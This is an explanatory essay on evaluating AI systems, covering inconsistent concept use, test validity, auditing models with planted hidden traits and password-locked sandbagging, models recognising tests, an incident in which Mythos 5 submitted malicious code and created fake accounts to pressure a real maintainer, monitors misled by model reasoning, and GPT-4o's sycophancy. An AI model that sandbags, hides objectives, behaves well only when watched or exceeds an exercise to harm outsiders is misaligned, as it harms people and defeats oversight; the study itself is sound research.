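In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. A person who gave both of these correct answers would be very unlikely to have chosen that word.

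Results differ widely between fields, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the published results averaged over the seven models, with the classification figures converted back to ordinary error rates.

| Field | Wrong classifications | Failed generations | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

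Classification errors were rarest in game theory, where the right answer follows from a calculation. They were most common for psychological biases, where the examples were Reddit posts by people asking if they were overreacting. The correct answer for these posts was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

The high failure rate for generating examples in game theory probably has a different cause. One task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can gain unless another loses. Someone who understands the concept could get this wrong at the first attempt, and each model wrote only one example per concept.

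The researchers did not test people on the same tasks, though the results would help. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they chose the examples for that purpose. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it. If so, a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people too. The critique guesses that people would still fail less often than the models did. It also halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, which makes the models appear to fail at generating and editing half as often as they did.

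Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions of the same kind. Adding the examples to the initial test improved the results only modestly. That modest improvement is weaker evidence than it seems if the model had to get all ten questions right, because a model that is right 90% of the time would do so in only 35% of attempts.

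Their test of self-contradiction depends less on the missing comparison with people. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own text was an example. The pupil who thinks a haiku follows a 5-8-5 pattern would pass this test, because he would write a 5-8-5 poem and call it a haiku. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, so some of their failures were not consistent misunderstandings like his. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

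The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect. The models also had to grade versions of their answers to which they had deliberately added a subtle error. About 31% of all the grades were wrong, meaning they differed from what the researchers expected. On this test, o3-mini did slightly worse than average, which suggests that spotting a subtle error is a different skill from recognising one's own haiku.

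*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions? (2025)* found a similar gap between explaining and applying. Putting definitions of the categories into the prompt improved the models' explanations but often did not make their classifications more accurate. On one set of sentence pairs, the models did best with no definition.

### Consistency in newer models

Newer models define and apply concepts better than those of early 2025, but they still contradict themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property and then to judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for examples of a concept and 0.67 for non-examples. These average 0.78, which matches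 the result for the nine older models after conversion to the same scale. The concepts and prompts were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but these results give no sign that the inconsistency has gone away.

In another of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, hardly better than chance, although it was given too few questions for a precise figure. A pupil who had just rewritten the question that way would easily answer it.

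A consistent model can still be unreliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a collection of medical mistakes that language models had made and physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. The study covered only ten models, so this may not hold in general. One possible explanation is that a model with a fixed wrong idea about a symptom will give the wrong advice and then judge it correct, as the pupil did with his 5-8-5 poem.

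A model with a regular misunderstanding may even be easier to examine than one whose answers vary from one question to the next. The misunderstanding affects many related answers, so an examiner who asks about that symptom in almost any form will find it. A short test is more likely to miss the errors of the less consistent model.

### Tests calibrated on people

An examination designed for humans can mislead when the candidate is not human, as psychologists would expect. They try out their questions on a sample of the people who will take the test, discard the questions that don't work and interpret scores only for that population. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

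The property a test needs before it can compare two groups is measurement invariance. Let $X$ be someone's answers, $\xi$ the ability or trait, and $g$ the group the person belongs to. The test is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers. People with the same ability then have the same chances of each answer, whatever their group. A reading test with a passage about cricket would fail this condition, because an Australian pupil would probably do better on it than an equally good reader from Canada. Psychologists can check for this by estimating how strongly each question is related to the trait in each group and comparing the results.

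Personality test scores can be misleading, because a model can score like an ordinary person even when its answers have nothing to do with the test's content. Many of these tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the score for some statements, so that "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" both measure how outgoing someone is. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 on the first statement and, after reversal, a 2 on the second. With equal numbers of both kinds, its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one large sample (2.9 to 3.7). Sühr and colleagues report that some models answer in roughly this way.

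For school subjects the problem is less extreme, because a correct answer in chemistry is correct whoever gives it. The difficulty is what examiners infer from it. Someone who passes a bar examination has spent years reading real cases and knows that a lawyer can't invent them. An American court sanctioned three lawyers in Wyoming after they cited cases that an AI system had made up. Sühr and colleagues give this as an example of the misplaced trust such test results can encourage. They want researchers to develop new tests based on how models actually differ, but accept that existing benchmarks are useful for ranking models, as the repeated ImageNet test suggests.

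Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, agrees that a score needs more support but would start from what psychologists know about people. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of a nomological network in 1955. It is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. In people, for example, reasoning includes continuing number sequences and drawing logical conclusions. It correlates with working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, and should be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence.

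A researcher would write down these relationships first, then build a test for each task and check whether the models' scores follow the expected pattern. If a model does very well on reasoning but very badly on working memory, either the tests are faulty or reasoning in language models is not quite the same as reasoning in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. He prefers this approach to one that requires an ability to exist inside the model and cause its answers, because research on the inner workings of networks has so far mostly explained much narrower behaviour. He also thinks researchers should start from theories of human abilities, because users will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend.

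That last point is persuasive, but some of the expected relationships are too easy to find. Scores on most benchmarks rise with model size, so we learn little about either reasoning or memory tests from finding that their scores rise together. Sühr and colleagues raise this problem when they suggest that tests of "intelligence" may mostly reflect the computation used in training. Checks where the theory predicts no correlation are more informative, because size alone would produce one.

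### What people conclude from one answer

Most users judge a model informally, without a nomological network. They ask it a few questions and use the answers to decide what else to trust it with, as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They point out that the distribution of inputs a model receives in use depends on the model itself, because users choose their questions according to what they think it can do.

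This can make a more capable model less accurate in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. A user who sees the second solve a problem in multivariable calculus naturally assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, as a human mathematician could. If this user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, only two-thirds of the answers are right.

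In an online survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict, and were more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one. People trust a model less on chemistry after it gets a simple question about colours wrong, but hardly more after it gets one right, which would be sensible if they were judging a person.

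The inference from one correct answer to another often failed for the models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but got a simple arithmetic problem wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

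Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers had the same weight. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last with a score of 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are serious. But with that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted, on average, that the model could answer the questions it got wrong. On those questions, people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 and 61% confident in Alpaca, which is almost no difference. It is more worrying that this figure was above 60% for every model.

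These figures rely on the small model's predictions of what people would think, and people may have become better at judging chatbots since 2024. Turing described the opposite mistake in 1950. People who had seen only simple, single-purpose machines concluded that all machines were like that, much as English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

### Where the comparison holds

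The same statistics apply to examining pupils and machines, and teaching to the test has the same effect on both. A model whose training data contains the test questions is like a pupil who has seen the paper beforehand. To prevent this, examination boards write new questions every year and keep them secret, which is good practice for benchmarks too.

Turing's follow-up questions also work when nobody knows the right answer. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey that economists use to find out how much cleaner rivers are worth to people. The models had to advise a household with a stated income on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost it a yearly tax for five years. In the first round, where the household earned $75,000 a year, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. In a separate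 test, the model was asked for the highest tax worth paying for a richer household, and its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. There is no official value for a clean river, but the recommendations from the two tests can't both be good advice.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every such test that the researchers could score. Their support fell as the tax rose, and they valued cleaner water more highly for richer households and for rivers near home. But they valued it about four and six times as highly as people in the original survey did. Alexander and Kling note that a model could also pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance.

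In some ways, a model is easier to examine than a pupil. It doesn't get tired, so a tester can ask it 40,000 questions instead of 40. The tester can also start a new conversation for each question, so the model can't learn from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues suggest asking the same question in several wordings, which human examinations rarely do. No school could make its pupils equally prepared, but Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can give two models the same extra training before a test.

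### Where it fails

A short examination shows less about a language model than about a pupil. Forty questions are enough for a pupil because the examiner already knows, from outside the examination, what kinds of mistakes pupils make. The experiments with haikus and payoff tables are imperfect, mainly because no people took part, but together with the models' self-contradictions they make it hard to maintain that language models make only human mistakes. A tester who gives a model a human examination can rely on the score to predict how it will do on more questions of the same kind, but needs a separate test to find out whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

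Even for people, examiners don't rely on a test score alone when mistakes are dangerous. A medical student who passes the written exams still has to treat patients under supervision before working alone. People who cite school examinations as a reason to trust a machine on its test score usually leave out this supervised stage.

Testers could in principle learn what mistakes models make, as teachers did with pupils, and write keystone questions based on those mistakes. The medical mistakes that physicians confirmed are a start. But a chemistry teacher can use a good question for 30 years, because each new class misunderstands chemistry in much the same way as the last. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may not share the old one's misunderstandings.

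## Experiments that compare questioning a model with looking inside it

A tester can record what every unit in a network does while the network answers. With an ordinary model, it is hard to judge whether this reveals more than further questions would, because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden trait, such as flattering its users, and ask investigators who don't know the trait to identify it. Since the researchers know the answer, they can compare how well investigators do when they only ask questions and when they also look inside. They call the trained model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

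In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described a contest of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a language model to seek high scores from the program that graded it, even by exploiting the program's flaws, and to hide this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams discovered the aim.

Teams in such contests can combine several kinds of evidence, so the score doesn't show what inspection contributed. For example, a team that can search the training data may find the trait there without learning anything from the weights. To isolate the effect of inspection, researchers have to change one tool at a time and repeat the contest many times. This is impractical with people, who can't play again once they know the answer.

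### Fifty-six models with planted traits

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 traits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Some traits, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in particular situations. The researchers planted each trait in two ways, one using 3,000 conversations that displayed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, the other using 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed their trait when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a milder and a stronger method. Combining the 14 traits, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models to hide them gave 56 models.

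The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to identify the planted trait. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Type | Runs that found the trait |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues plain text from varied openings | black-box | 58.0% |
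| The model writes the user's messages in varied conversations | black-box | 53.2% |
| The model continues replies that begin in varied ways | black-box | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | black-box | 35.5% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri | black-box | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

In the three best-performing set-ups, a second language model supplied varied inputs. When the agent had to come up with the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

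The other four white-box tools included one that broke the network's activity into patterns that people can often name, and one that passed the activity to a language model trained to describe it. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their trait from documents and had only the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

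One trait was to give Anthropic researchers only praise and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the trait in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model's text supplied a condition that a tester would otherwise have had to think of unprompted, like Pomerleau's guardrails.

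These results seem to support Hinton's view that people should judge networks by how they perform, but the results partly reflect the agent's skill, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tool outputs. One model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems. A white-box tool gave the agent a good clue by pointing to the input formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

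How the researchers planted the trait mattered at least as much as which tool they used. The best tool found the trait in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the conversation-trained models that were trained more strongly not to confess, the average across all tools was 22%.

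These rates affect how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose the auditor thinks beforehand that a model has a hidden trait with probability $p$, and the audit finds such traits with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability is

$$P(\text{trait}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10%, a clean audit lowers it to about 4.5% when the detection rate is 58%, but only to 8% when the rate is 22%.

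### Models that pretend to be weaker

Real audits raise false alarms, but AuditBench could not measure them because every model in it had a planted trait. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that a dangerous model appears safe to release. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic.

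One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not made to underperform, but the team could add odd habits to any of the five models, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse a second team of investigators. That team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the two underperforming models. They could question the models, read transcripts and use probes that look for signs of deception in a network's activity.

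The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. If they had accused nobody, they would have been right about three. Taylor and colleagues attribute this mainly to relying too much on transcripts and questions, because the innocent models' odd habits made them look suspicious. The team that built the sandbaggers had also trained them to copy the answers of a real weaker model, so the sandbaggers' transcripts contained nothing unusual.

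The probes did better than questioning and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But double negatives set them off too, and the investigators had trouble working out how far to trust them. (Srivastava's favourable result for white-box testers assumes that the tester already knows how accurate the probe is.)

The investigators then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. This method requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, because the tester only compares the scores before and after training. But training sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training more for removing sandbagging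 before a test than for detecting it.

The contest had only five models and one team of investigators, too few to give reliable detection rates. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no right answers about 19% of the time. The contrast with AuditBench still has a plausible explanation. A model that flatters its users does so in its answers, so an investigator can find the trait by asking enough varied questions, but a sandbagger that needs a password gives ordinary answers to anyone who doesn't know it.

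### Natural traits and planted ones

Developers don't plant traits in commercial models for auditors to find. An unwanted trait in a commercial model probably comes from training on a vast range of material, and it may be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted traits are easier to find than those that develop gradually. Training a model on one narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, while a gradually acquired trait may be spread more widely. They mention a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activity before and after such training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than one that could only ask questions. Inspection clearly succeeded here, but this method requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the trait.

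Planted traits can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers had learned directly to do badly, without thinking about it. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also notice the investigators' methods and resist them, which the planted sandbaggers did not do.

The training can also damage the model and distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to apply a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. That training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reason when an investigator asked them to explain a decision. Questioning then fails because of how the researchers planted the rule, and it might not fail with a model that could still hold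 a conversation.

Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models to follow the same rules with a gentler method, which compares good answers with bad ones instead of having the model copy examples. This restored much of their general ability. The more ability a model regained, the more its rule became detectable with the logit lens, a white-box tool that translates activity partway through a network into the words it is heading towards. In another collection of 19 models with harmless quirks, the tool's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. Those models shared only three quirks and a handful of training methods, so they are weaker evidence than 19 independent cases would be. Still, both results suggest that experiments on damaged models can understate how useful inspection would be on a working one.

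### Models that recognise a test

Planted traits stay the same during an audit, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would otherwise, and asking more questions of the same kind won't reveal the difference. AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 led to unusually detailed measurements. In a hacking exercise, AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious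 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a fully simulated environment. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

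With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Asking a model about an action and giving it the chance to act are both black-box tests, but they gave opposite results in this experiment. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A tester who had only asked would have passed these models. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

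Järviniemi and colleagues could also read the models' full reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any consideration of possible harm to real people. The models' answers to questions about the maintainer often contained bad arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that their evidence is text the models wrote, which is hard to verify.

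They then used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
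| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse when an attack is easier.

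Recognising different things about such a test can bias a model's results in opposite directions. If the model notices that the internet is simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. This makes Astra's 32% hard to interpret, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

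A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave well for that reason, which makes it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap still means that a tester can't assume a model hasn't recognised a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Similarly, of two Claude models from 2025, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked.

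The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also recognised the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment (acting as intended more reliably).

The 3/n rule is also less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model completes 300 random exercises without an attack, the rule normally puts an upper limit of 1% on its attack rate. But if the model recognised 270 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, only the other 30 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 10%. If it recognised all 300, the results set no upper limit on its attack rate elsewhere.

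Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour just because a model describes its surroundings as simulated, since Mythos 5 also described a real person as simulated.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Developers have to combine such imperfect evidence to judge whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It gives four reasons to think that Anthropic has not missed any severe, pervasive misalignment in its models: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment which appears only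 in certain contexts is harder to find than Anthropic expects.

METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

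AISI's report describes a separate incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5 had also argued that its targets were simulated. Anthropic concluded that its monitor, a program that checks records of the model's work afterwards, would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. Reading the model's reasoning gave AISI some of its best evidence, but it can also mislead a monitor that accepts the model's arguments.

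Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The review is therefore an informed opinion about an argument, not a new test of the models. Because that opinion depends mainly on the models' limited abilities, it will be less reassuring about more capable models unless methods for detecting misalignment also improve.

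## What happened after systems passed their tests

Google's eye-screening software, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Waymo's robotaxis all had problems in use that earlier test results had not predicted, each for a different reason.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 eye doctors for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and its national programme screened fewer than half of them each year. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network from Google on 25,326 photographs from that programme. The network found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the programme's graders found 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of the other photographs, compared with 98% for the graders.

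These figures exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the network, the human grader or both had judged them unreadable. The researchers warned that the exclusions might have inflated the results, and recommended studying what happens when software gives a clinic immediate feedback on image quality.

Google's researchers then studied how such a system worked in practice. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The system accepted only photographs above a certain quality, which the clinics often lacked the conditions to produce. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the system rejected more than 20% of patients' images because of problems such as variable lighting.

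Rejected photographs don't lower an accuracy figure that counts only readable ones, but they do create work, and the software was meant to relieve a shortage of specialists. About 12% of the photographs in the 2019 test showed disease that needed a referral. At that rate, if 1,000 patients have one readable photograph each, a network with the accuracy measured in the test refers about 157 of them. If it instead rejects 200 of the photographs and the clinic sends those patients to a specialist too, the total is about 325, roughly twice as many.

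Bad photographs made up 15% of the original collection, so they were to be expected in Thailand, but the reported accuracy didn't include them. The post office would make the same mistake if it removed every smudged digit from its test set and then used the network on all its mail.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

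OpenAI had tested the update with its usual question sets on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model. The company had also given it to a small number of ordinary users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The results on the question sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model.

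None of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

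The trial with users avoided the problem of choosing inputs, because people typed whatever they wanted. Its weakness was the test oracle. OpenAI judged the answers by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. People often like flattery, so a flattering answer could count as a success. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing this problem.

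The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the model was trained to please its users and then judged favourably in the trial for doing so.

OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Together, they may have made the model sycophantic, much as a detector can pass tests in snow and tests at night but fail in snow at night. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it without the training data and the intermediate versions of the model.

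OpenAI also observed that many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in these conversations than in ones about spreadsheets, and it may also be more common. In 2026 Anthropic studied how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, it reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. A test set with very few conversations about spirituality would therefore underestimate the rate of sycophancy for people who mostly discuss it.

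OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back a release over such problems even when the metrics look good. The new tests are specific to sycophancy. The promise may be more useful against the next fault that no test covers, because it gives weight to a tester who can say only that something feels wrong.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The regulator opened an investigation with this document that October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus but then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off.

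Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, the feature sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

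Most of the 100 million miles were therefore weak evidence about the new version. Failures were also rare. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between September 25 and November 14, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, though the police must have missed some violations. At that rate, a 100,000-mile test drive would have had a 92% chance of producing no violations. A staged test with a parked school bus might have found the fault in an afternoon, provided the scene also led the software to classify the car as being in the way. The recall report does not list the tests that the August release had passed.

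None of these incidents led to a collision, so they did not affect Waymo's crash statistics. The cars could therefore have an excellent crash record while breaking a rule that exists to protect children. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, while preparing the recall, pointed out that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

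Waymo wrote a fix, validated it and installed it on every affected car by November 17, 2025. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka (2025), an official at the regulator, asked Waymo whether it would comply.

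The violations continued after the fix, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators of an incident in Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car behaved correctly until the assistant gave it a wrong answer, so a test of the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure.

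The investigators later added a March 25 incident to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that the total number of incidents is hidden.

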